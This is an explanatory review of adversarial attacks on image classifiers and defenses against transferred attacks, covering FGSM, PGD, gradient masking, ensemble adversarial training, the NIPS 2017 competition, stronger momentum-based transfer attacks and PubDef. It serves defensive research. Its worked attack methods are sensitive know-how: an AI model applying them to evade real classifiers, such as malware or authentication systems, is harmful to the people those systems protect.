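# Ensemble Adversarial Training and Model Diversity as Defenses Against Transferred Attacks

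## Transferred attacks and which attacker a defense is meant to stop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most research uses images. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a stop sign can make a classifier label it a yield sign, even though it still looks like a stop sign to a person. According to Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to do this to deep image classifiers, in 2013. Szegedy's group also noticed that an example built to fool one model often fools others, even models with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker who cannot see inside a company's model (the target) can therefore build an adversarial example on a model they can see inside (the surrogate) and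 send it to the target. This is called a transferred attack.

To make "slightly" exact, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is usually the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel. They then report a model's clean accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this kind of limit a poor match for real threats, but they keep it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

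### A one-step attack, and why it carries over

The attacker has to know which way to push each pixel. The gradient gives the answer. Training a model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

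x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

A toy classifier takes four pixels, each between 0 and 1, and classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 or a 7. It multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −1, 3, −2), adds up the results and outputs "3" if the sum is positive. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5), the sum is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.5, and "3" is correct. The loss rises as the sum falls, so the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights by ε = 0.1 and raises the ones with negative weights by the same amount. The new image is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6). Its sum is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the classifier outputs "7".

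The sum fell by 0.8, which is ε times the total of the absolute weights (0.1 × 8). For a linear classifier, no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. The damage also grows with the number of pixels. If the weights kept the same average size in an image of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), a budget of about 0.00013 would shift the sum by the same amount. That is roughly a thirtieth of the smallest step an 8-bit pixel can record. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the same attack on a real linear classifier for 3s and 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

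Neural networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts PGD from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it uses ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and 7 or 20 steps of size 2. PGD would gain nothing over FGSM against the toy classifier, whose gradient points the same way everywhere.

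Now suppose the attacker has access only to the toy classifier, A, and sends the image built using A to two other classifiers that also label the original correctly.

| Classifier | Weights | Sum on the original image | Sum on the image built against A | Sum on an image built against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, 3, −2) | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | (1, −3, 3, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
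| C | (2, 2, −3, −0.6) | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.16 |

B shares only one weight with A and has the opposite sign on the fourth pixel, yet the transferred image harms B nearly as much as an image built with full knowledge of B. The attack only needs the perturbation's combined effect across all the pixels to move B's sum in the attacker's direction. C is no more robust than the others when attacked directly, but the image built on A moves C's sum in the opposite direction. A defender worried about transferred attacks would like images built on any surrogate to fail against their model in the same way.

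Examples built to fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the models learning similar functions, which makes them vulnerable to changing the input in similar directions. When a deep network and a shallow linear one both misclassified an example built on the deep one, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The researchers also trained twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds and combined them. The combination misclassified 87.9% of the examples built on just one of the twelve. They attribute a significant share of transferred mistakes to linear behaviour, but don't claim it accounts for all of them.

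### Four attackers

The weakest attacker downloads a public model for the same task, runs an attack on it and submits the result to the target. This takes no training data or training run and, under the definition of a transferred attack in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), no queries to the target while building the example. The attacker still has to choose a surrogate, and it isn't obvious how. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their own robustness, drew one from each tenth of the ranking and used each to attack the rest with nine methods. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks ran from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the method, so robustness is not a dependable guide, although ten surrogates per coefficient are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The choice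 can still matter a good deal. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that under the usual test (ε = 16/255, with any wrong label counted as a success) a well-chosen surrogate is enough for a high success rate, and concludes that the test can overestimate genuine transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of hundreds of papers, found no standard way of evaluating these attacks. A transfer rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the surrogate, perturbation budget and attack goal.

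A stronger attacker trains a surrogate to resemble the target, which requires either data like the target's own or the target's answers to chosen inputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that needs only the answers, with no access to the target's internals. Against digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, the researchers started with 100 images, had the target label them and trained a surrogate on those labels. They then shifted each image in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, had the target label the new images and trained again, doubling the set each round. After 800 queries, FGSM examples from a simple linear surrogate fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. The perturbations were large, at 0.3 of the full pixel range, and the task was easy to imitate. Amazon's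 documentation indicated that its model was also linear, which the researchers offer as the reason the attack did so well there. They never found out which technique Google used.

The next attacker repeatedly queries the target and uses each answer to adjust one particular example. This attacker needs no surrogate but must be able to send many inputs without being stopped. The strongest attacker is white-box, meaning they have the weights and can compute gradients on the target itself. They can also run the model privately and do everything the other three attackers can. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to the white-box attacker therefore implies robustness to the others, but the reverse does not hold.

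Any of the four attackers can be adaptive, meaning that they know which defense is in place and design the attack around it. An adaptive attacker with public models skips the ones the defender is likely to have prepared for. One who trains a surrogate gives it the same defense as the target, and one who queries the target spreads the queries over many accounts if the defender is watching for bursts. An attacker who has the weights looks for the part of the defense that makes standard attacks fail and works around it. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender may keep a small, replaceable secret such as a key but must assume that the method is public. They consider a test against attackers who don't adapt to be "of very limited utility".

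### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The standard answer to the white-box attacker is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on those worst cases, averaged over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so for each batch of images the trainer approximates the solution by running PGD against the current model, then updates the weights using the perturbed images.

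Adversarial training multiplies the computation and lowers clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step white-box PGD. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the attacker. With 7-step PGD throughout, its accuracy was 86.0% on examples transferred from an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% on examples from a separate copy trained with the same defense, and 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own weights. The first attack lowered accuracy only slightly from the clean level. Much of the drop comes from the attacker adapting to the defense, which doesn't require access to the weights.

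Gradient masking can also make a defense look stronger than it is, because the model's gradients mislead attacks although successful attacks still exist. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this on a digit classifier trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time when computed on the model itself and 38.54% of the time when computed on a surrogate. The attacker with less access succeeded almost four times as often, which should not happen if the model's own gradients are a reliable guide to its weak points. When they raised the training budget to 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%.

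Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list that reversal as a warning sign in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Other signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, and an attack that fails to reach 100% success even with an unlimited budget. They examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine learning conference that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, for instance by substituting a smooth approximation for any step without a usable gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have exposed masking in a much newer defense. Masked gradients don't stop an attacker who builds examples on a surrogate, and a weak white-box attack can make a defense against transferred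 attacks look far more general than it is.

### Whether stopping transferred attacks is enough

Defenders use three approaches against transferred attacks. Some train one model on adversarial examples, some of which were made on other, already trained models. Others train several models together so that their weaknesses differ, then combine their outputs. Still others deploy models or safeguards that already differ side by side, so that an attack has to get past more than one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) named the first approach ensemble adversarial training, after the group of models that supplies the examples. The name misleads many newcomers, because the method produces a single model that makes predictions without any voting.

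Tramèr and colleagues call security without white-box guarantees "a reasonable and more tractable goal" for deployed models, and the accuracy lost to white-box defenses supports their view. Attackers can easily make adversarial examples from public models, and an undefended model can fail on them completely. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, measured an undefended classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, at 80.4% clean accuracy and 0.0% under the strongest transferred attack they tried. The best white-box adversarial training available to them raised accuracy under attack to 36.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 63.0%, a loss of 17 points that affects ordinary users even when there is no attack. Training only against transferred attacks brought their own model to about 62% under attack and lowered clean accuracy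 by roughly two points.

The objection to defending only against transferred attacks is that attackers change method. Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who neither trains a surrogate nor sends repeated queries, and they leave attackers who do either to other measures such as secret weights, rate limits and monitoring. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries to train a surrogate, and they warn that colluding users can split the queries among themselves, which makes them hard to detect. A defense against transferred attacks also does not carry over to an attacker with the weights. Mądry and colleagues observe that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for models trained the way Tramèr and colleagues propose. This does not contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who claimed robustness only against attackers without the weights. For that reason, Athalye and colleagues left the method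 out of the nine defenses they examined.

Whether resisting transferred attacks is enough depends mostly on the consequences of a failed attempt. Sitawarin and colleagues have in mind tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where one failure exposes the attacker. The first attempt has to work, so a model that resists examples made on public surrogates removes the attacker's best option. Where failures carry no penalty and accounts are easy to open, an attacker whose transferred examples fail will start querying the model, and accuracy under transferred attack is at best an upper limit on the model's accuracy against that attacker.

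## Training one model on adversarial examples from static models

Adversarial training with PGD takes so much computation that researchers working on ImageNet first tried a faster version, which makes each adversarial example in a single step. Alexey Kurakin and two colleagues at Google Brain trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier, this way. The model resisted one-step attacks even when the attacker had its weights. Many-step attacks still fooled it, but because examples made with many steps rarely transferred between models, the Google researchers concluded that it should also withstand attackers who lacked its weights. Tramèr and colleagues found that it did not, and designed ensemble adversarial training to fix the problem.

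### How one-step training goes wrong

The Google researchers used a variant of FGSM called Step-LL. FGSM raises the loss on the correct label, whereas Step-LL lowers the loss on y_LL, the label that the model considers least likely for the image:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y_LL))

Adversarial training is meant to lower the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget, but training with a one-step attack lowers it only on the perturbation that the attack finds. That loss can become small because the model becomes robust to all perturbations within the budget, or because the loss surface becomes so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to the worst perturbation. In the second case, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate global minimum, the one-step attack produces harmless images and misses the dangerous ones. The training loss is low in both cases,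 so nothing in the procedure favours the robust model.

Suppose an attacker can brighten or darken one pixel by up to 8 steps, and the loss on the unchanged image is 0.10. Darkening the pixel raises the loss slowly, to 0.15 at the limit. Brightening it by one step lowers the loss to 0.08, but each further step adds 0.3, so the loss reaches 2.18 at the limit. The gradient at the unchanged image shows only that darkening raises the loss, so FGSM darkens the pixel by 8 steps. The model is therefore trained on an example with a loss of 0.15, although the worst-case loss is 2.18.

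To test whether something similar had happened to the Google model, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from one Step-LL step with the loss from an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. The single step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on average on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The ratio fell from 17% to 8% for Inception ResNet v2, a more accurate network trained the same way. On Inception v3, adversarial training also reduced the cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained model had larger gradients than the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10 on average), so a flatter loss surface would not explain these results.

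Transferred examples revealed the masking. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of the Step-LL examples made on itself but between 35.2% and 36.3% of those made on each of four other models. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen a slight version of this reversal on handwritten digits. Examples made on the adversarially trained model were also less effective against undefended models. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples from an ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% of those from the adversarially trained one. If the model had only learned to resist the attack, examples made on it should have harmed other models just as much, so training had weakened the attack itself.

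If the curvature is confined to a small area around each image, an attacker can step out of that area before computing the gradient. The random-step attack (R+FGSM, or R+Step-LL when it uses the least likely label) first moves every pixel by α in a random direction and then spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step:

x₁ = x + α · sign(random noise)
x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ L(x₁, y))

In the one-pixel example with α = 4, half of the random steps brighten the pixel, and from there the gradient leads to 2.18. On ImageNet, with α set to half the budget, adding the random step raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, and that of the undefended version from 69.6% to 80.0%. An iterative attack with two gradient steps needs twice as many gradient computations but reached only 58.3% on the adversarially trained model, so using half of the budget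 for random noise worked better than using it to follow the model's own gradient. The random step is mainly useful to an attacker who has the weights, because it made examples transfer less well. Examples made on an ordinary Inception v3 caused a 30.7% error rate on the adversarially trained one with the random step and 35.6% without it.

The problem also appeared on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One-step training lowered the share of the optimal loss that the attack reached from 17% to 0% for one small network and from 25% to 0% for another. For a third network, the share fell from 23% to 1%, but only from 25% to 8% when the network randomly dropped a fifth of the input pixels during training. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that dropping pixels varies the attacks the model sees in training. They didn't use it on ImageNet because other researchers had found that it lowers accuracy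 there considerably.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried the random-step attack as a training method on MNIST. The resulting network classified over 90% of random-step examples correctly but only 18.0% of the examples from 20-step PGD. However, in a note added to their paper in 2020, they report that Eric Wong and others had since trained models with a similar random-step attack and, by tuning the step sizes and stopping training early, obtained white-box robustness comparable to that from many-step training.

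### Taking examples from models that do not change

One-step training can reach the degenerate minimum because the weights being trained also determine the attack. Ensemble adversarial training breaks this link for some of the examples by generating them on static models, which are already trained and whose weights stay fixed. Distorting the new model's gradients does not weaken those examples.

1. Choose the static models. For one Inception v3, Tramèr and colleagues used an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2, which is another standard image classifier. For a second Inception v3, they added an ordinary Inception ResNet v2. For their Inception ResNet v2, they used ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2.
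2. For each batch of images, pick one source at random from the static models and the model in training.
3. Use Step-LL on that source to make adversarial examples from half of the images in the batch, and keep the correct labels.
4. Update the new model's weights on the mixed batch and move on to the next one.

Counting the model in training, the first Inception v3 had three sources of adversarial examples and the second had four. Because the static models never change, a trainer can compute their gradients once for the whole training set. Only every third or fourth batch then needs a fresh attack, so the average batch takes less computation than in standard adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues didn't store the gradients in advance, and they had to reduce the batch to 16 images on each of 50 machines to fit all the models in memory. Training also converged more slowly. The two Inception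 v3 models needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the Google model, and Inception ResNet v2 needed 175 instead of about 160. The researchers attribute the slower convergence to harder examples and smaller batches.

They then attacked the finished models using three held-out models: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. A low error rate against attacks from the static models might have meant only that the new model had learned to handle those particular sources. But the held-out models were closely related to the static ones and were trained on the same photographs, so the test gives little evidence about attacks from very different surrogates.

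The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect robustness beyond the static models. It comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. Each static model's attack produces its own distribution of images, A₁ to A_k, and a future attacker will produce another, A*. With probability at least 1 − p, every model in the class being trained satisfies

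|error on A* − training error on A₁, …, A_k| ≤ disc(A_train, A*) + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

Here N is the number of training examples, and R_N measures how easily models of this class can fit random noise. R_N and the last term shrink as N grows, but the discrepancy, disc, does not. For one static attack, the discrepancy is the largest change, over all pairs of models in the class, in how often the two models give the same answer on that attack's images versus the future attacker's. With several static attacks, disc is the average of these values. For example, if there is one static attack and two models agree on 70% of its images but only 40% of the future attacker's, the discrepancy is at least 0.3, and the theorem allows the error rate on the new attack to be 30 points higher than in training.

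Tramèr and colleagues informally describe the condition as a future attacker being, on average, not "much stronger" than the static ones. The formal condition is more about similarity, and roughly requires the new attack to rank models by robustness in the same order as the training attacks do. A defender can't check this for an attack that doesn't exist yet, and an attacker who knows about the defense will look for one that breaks the condition. Stronger formal guarantees seemed out of reach to the researchers for a task the size of ImageNet, so they turned to experiments.

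### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues ran five attack methods on each of the three held-out models and on all three combined, which made 20 transferred attacks on each target. They used 10,000 test images and a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the highest error rate that any single attack caused.

| Model | Training | Error on clean images | Error under white-box Step-LL | Highest error under a transferred attack |
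|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial, three sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial, four sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
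| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial, three sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The best model, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, had an error rate only 6.8 points higher under the worst transferred attack than on clean images. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.6 points lower than with ordinary training, while the Inception v3 models lost 1.6 and 2.2 points.

Adding another static model, which raised the number of sources from three to four, lowered the worst error under transferred attacks only from 34.0% to 33.4%. It also raised the error under white-box Step-LL from 30.0% to 43.3%, because only a quarter of the adversarial examples, instead of a third, now came from the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from decoupling, meaning that the model in training no longer controlled all of its own attacks, and that the diversity of attacks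 added little. The one-step attack's share of the iterative attack's loss supports this conclusion. It recovered from 7% to 13% with three sources and 18% with four, close to the 19% for an ordinary Inception v3.

The MNIST results are more mixed, and diversity did matter there. For one network, the worst transferred error fell from 29.3% with one-step training to 17.2% with a single static model and 14.5% with three. For another, a fully connected network that was nearly linear and so less prone to the degenerate minimum, a single static model raised the worst error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while three lowered it to 29.8%. The ImageNet comparison added only one static model, an Inception ResNet v2, to a set that already contained an Inception v3. It is good evidence that decoupling helps, but weak evidence about what a more varied set of static models could do.

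A separate measurement indicates that the improvement was not just another form of gradient masking. For 500 correctly classified images, the researchers counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations aligned with the gradient, up to 100, would each fool the model. With one-step adversarial training and a perturbation budget of 10/256 or more, about 80% of the images had none and most of the rest had more than 90, which is the split that masked gradients would produce. With ensemble adversarial training, only a small fraction of images had a large number of these perturbations.

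The ensemble-trained models still had error rates similar to those of the one-step model against white-box iterative and random-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues add that an attacker who lacks the weights but can see the model's confidence scores could estimate its gradient through queries and then use the random-step attack.

The method also works when the defender lacks the compute to retrain a whole model. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) froze a vision transformer, an image model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and trained only a small classifier on top for a nine-class version of ImageNet. Ordinary PGD adversarial training of that classifier worked for small perturbation budgets but collapsed for larger ones. They then trained it on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples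 made on one static surrogate. It was 66% accurate on examples made on a larger transformer, compared with 7.7% for the undefended classifier, and lost about 4 points of clean accuracy. The attacks were made on undefended models, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who trains a surrogate with the same defense.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger test, which Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Teams submitted attacks or defenses, and the organisers ran every attack against every defense. The attackers couldn't query the defenses. The final round used 5,000 secret images and perturbation budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. It drew 107 defenses, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one. A defense's score was its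 average accuracy over all the attacks.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against the runner-up's 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model publicly, and the organisers kept it in the competition as a baseline. Other teams could now compute its gradients, and many built their own defenses on top of it.

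| Defense in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL: a network that removes the perturbation first | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim: random resizing and padding, then the released model | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes: random changes to the image, then the released model | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released model on its own | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

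The average scores overstate the defenses' robustness because many of the attacks aimed for a particular label, and even the best of these succeeded only 40.2% of the time. A real attacker would use the strongest attack available, and against that attack the winning defense was right about one time in eight. The released model's score fell from 95.3% to 77.3% for at least two reasons. The attacks improved between rounds and the model's weights became public, but the scores can't separate these effects. Its worst-case score of 1.9% is expected for a model that was never robust to white-box attacks.

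Tramèr and colleagues point out that the defenses built on their model did better in the worst case than the winner, and that Moraes's kept 53.6% accuracy even against attacks aimed at the released weights. Random changes to the image explain part of this result, since the released model alone did much worse. The attackers could not query the final defenses or design attacks around them, so the 53.6% figure does not show how well the model or the random changes would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

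### Stronger transferred attacks

In the original ImageNet tests, the most effective transferred attacks were the simple one-step ones. Iterative attacks transferred worse, and attacking all three held-out models at once was no more effective than attacking them individually. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain the weakness of iterative attacks as a kind of overfitting. Many small steps exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. A single large step goes wrong in a different way, because it assumes that the loss is linear over the whole budget. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

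g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁
x ← x + α · sign(g)

The division puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale, and the attack works best with μ near 1. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 0.3, −0.2 and 0.25 over three steps, each of which uses a third of the budget. An ordinary iterative attack brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again, so it ends a third of the way to the limit. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.3, then 0.1, then 0.35, so the momentum attack brightens the pixel at every step and reaches the limit.

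The researchers also attack several surrogates at once by averaging their raw output scores before computing the loss. They compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data. An example that fools more surrogates should generalise better, just as a model trained on more data does.

The three ensemble-trained models have since become standard targets for testing new transfer attacks. The table below gives the share of images on which attacks with a budget of 16/255 succeeded.

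| Attack | Surrogates | Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, four sources | Inception ResNet v2 | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception ResNet v2 | 13.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% | Dong and colleagues |
| Iterative FGSM | Inception ResNet v2 | 8.9% | 7.8% | 5.8% | Dong and colleagues |
| Momentum | Inception ResNet v2 | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% | Dong and colleagues |
| Momentum | Six models, including the other two ensemble-trained ones | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% | Dong and colleagues |

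The first three rows use the surrogate that did best with momentum. These success rates are not directly comparable with the error rates Tramèr and colleagues report, because Dong and colleagues tested only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. Measured on such images, the 27.0% worst-case error of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 corresponds to a success rate of about 8%, which the six-surrogate attack roughly tripled.

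An attacker can get these results without ensemble-trained surrogates. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) repeated the momentum attack with four undefended surrogates and reported success rates of 39.7%, 35.5% and 23.8% on the same three targets.

Other researchers altered the image before computing each gradient, for example by resizing or shifting it, so that the perturbation would depend less on one surrogate's response to one exact image. The translation-invariant attack approximates the effect of processing many shifted copies by blurring a single gradient. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), a version that combined this blurring with random input changes fooled eight defenses 82% of the time on average, using four undefended surrogates.

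By 2022, combining these methods had removed most of the remaining protection. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) used the same four surrogates as the 2021 test and three unseen targets, apparently the same ensemble-trained models. The baseline, momentum with a combination of input changes, fooled the three targets on 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of images. The paper's method averaged more than 98.6% across all seven models. Even if it always fooled the four surrogates, it must have averaged about 97% on the three unseen targets.

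Two of the surrogates in those tests, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, had the same architectures as static models that supplied training examples for the defense. The ensemble-trained models had therefore learned to resist one-step examples from networks like these, but they failed on examples that better methods made on the same kinds of network. The theorem's condition excludes this case. The tests favour the attacker, since the surrogates include undefended versions of the target architectures and the success criterion is the lenient one that *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* criticises. The older attacks that the defense withstood benefited from the same criterion.

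Tramèr and colleagues amended their abstract in April 2020 to say that later attacks could significantly reduce their models' accuracy. The strongest attack they knew of, by Wu and others, relies on gradients from the shortcut connections in residual networks and reduced the accuracy of their best ImageNet model to 22%. They maintain that ensemble adversarial training still improves a model's robustness to such attacks compared with no defense. But they regard it as superseded by many-step adversarial training, which other researchers had by then scaled to ImageNet. They describe many-step training as the best available approach whether or not the attacker has access to the model's weights.

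Later results from Sitawarin and colleagues count against that judgement when the attacker lacks the model's weights. Their model, trained only against transferred attacks, withstood such attacks far better than the best model they could find that used multi-step adversarial training.

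## Choosing which public models to train against

The model in that comparison came from PubDef (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which also trains one network on adversarial examples from static models. PubDef differs from ensemble adversarial training in two main ways. The network being trained never generates its own adversarial examples, and the researchers choose the static models, which they call sources, by a rule meant to cover everything an attacker could download.

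### A countable set of attacks

The assumed attacker can inspect every public model trained for the same task and knows the published methods for making examples transfer. This attacker can't train or fine-tune a network, either because no suitable training data is public or because the work would cost more than the attack is worth. The attacker can submit adversarial images to the target but can't refine them over many queries. The defender knows the same public models.

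Sitawarin and colleagues concede on their project page that this attacker is weaker than the usual ones. They argue that the attack should become the most common because it takes the fewest resources, and that other security measures don't stop it. The attacker makes the image on someone else's model and submits it once, so the operator has no suspicious activity to detect.

These restrictions also limit the attacks to a finite list. Each attack pairs one public model with one method, so 24 models and 11 methods give 264 attacks. A white-box attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget, which is a far larger set to defend against.

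### Why one model beats a choice of specialists

Sitawarin and colleagues model the contest as a game in which the defender tries to maximize accuracy under attack and the attacker tries to minimize it. For a small version, they used four public CIFAR-10 models and one attack method, PGD. They trained four defended models, each on clean images and adversarial examples generated from one public model. The attacker then picks a public model and the defender picks a defended one, without knowing each other's choice.

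Suppose there are only two sources, and each defended model is right 95% of the time on examples from its own source and 45% of the time on the other's. If the defender always deploys the same model, the attacker will use the other source and accuracy will be 45%. Picking between the models with equal probability gives an average accuracy of 70%, whichever source the attacker uses. No other strategy guarantees more, since the attacker can also choose at random and leave the defender with the wrong model half of the time.

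With the four real models, optimal play on both sides gave the defender 73.0% accuracy. The researchers then trained one model on examples from all four sources with equal weight, and it was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accurate against the four attacks. An attacker who knows these figures will use the second source, and the defender still gets 90.4%. Choosing at random between specialists averages their successes with their failures. Training a single network to resist all four perturbations of the same image means the defender doesn't have to guess which attack is coming. The game doesn't guarantee that one network can resist all four attacks at once, but this one evidently could.

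The training loss for the single model is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y) ]

where f is the network with weights θ, xᵢ is the image after attack i and πᵢ is the probability that the defender assigns to that attack. The first term protects clean accuracy. If one πᵢ is 1 and the others are 0, the result is a specialist again. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an optimal pair of strategies for the game between specialists, and a standard method (linear programming) finds it. The theorem doesn't apply once the defender can choose any network weights, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute the optimum.

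The researchers therefore compared several simple ways of setting πᵢ: equal weights, one randomly chosen attack per training step, only the one or two attacks that currently do the most damage, and weights that follow a running average of each attack's loss or error rate. For example, running losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would give the last attack half of the total weight. Accuracy under the worst attack ranged only from 86.1% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 57.3% to 63.0% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, accuracy was lowest when training used the single most damaging attack at each step. This method is the closest equivalent to the worst-case training of Mądry and colleagues, and it was not the best choice on any dataset.

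The defender can make all the training examples in advance. In PGD adversarial training, if one pass through the data takes time T, 50 passes take 50T. PubDef takes 16T once to make four perturbed versions of every image on each of four sources, then about 0.2T per pass, for a total of 26T over 50 passes. By the same arithmetic, making one version instead of four would reduce the total to 14T, and it lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

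### One source from each kind of training

Training against all 24 public models would cost much more, so the defender needs a smaller set. Sitawarin and colleagues considered diversity of architecture, of training method and of data augmentation, and found that the training procedure had the largest effect. They sort public models into four kinds:

- normal models, trained without any defense;
- l∞-robust models, adversarially trained against a limit on the change to each pixel, which is the budget used so far;
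- l2-robust models, adversarially trained against a limit on the total size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot;
- corruption-robust models, trained to cope with ordinary damage to images, such as noise or blur.

The selection then works as follows.

1. Take the public model most robust to white-box l∞ attacks, the one most robust to white-box l2 attacks, the most corruption-robust one and any normal one.
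2. Train the defended model on PGD examples from these four.
3. Measure its accuracy against transferred attacks from every public model.
4. If some other model produces a much more damaging attack than the chosen model of the same kind, swap it in.

The researchers made no swaps for CIFAR-10 and one each for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They had only three sources for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 because public l2-robust models are hard to find.

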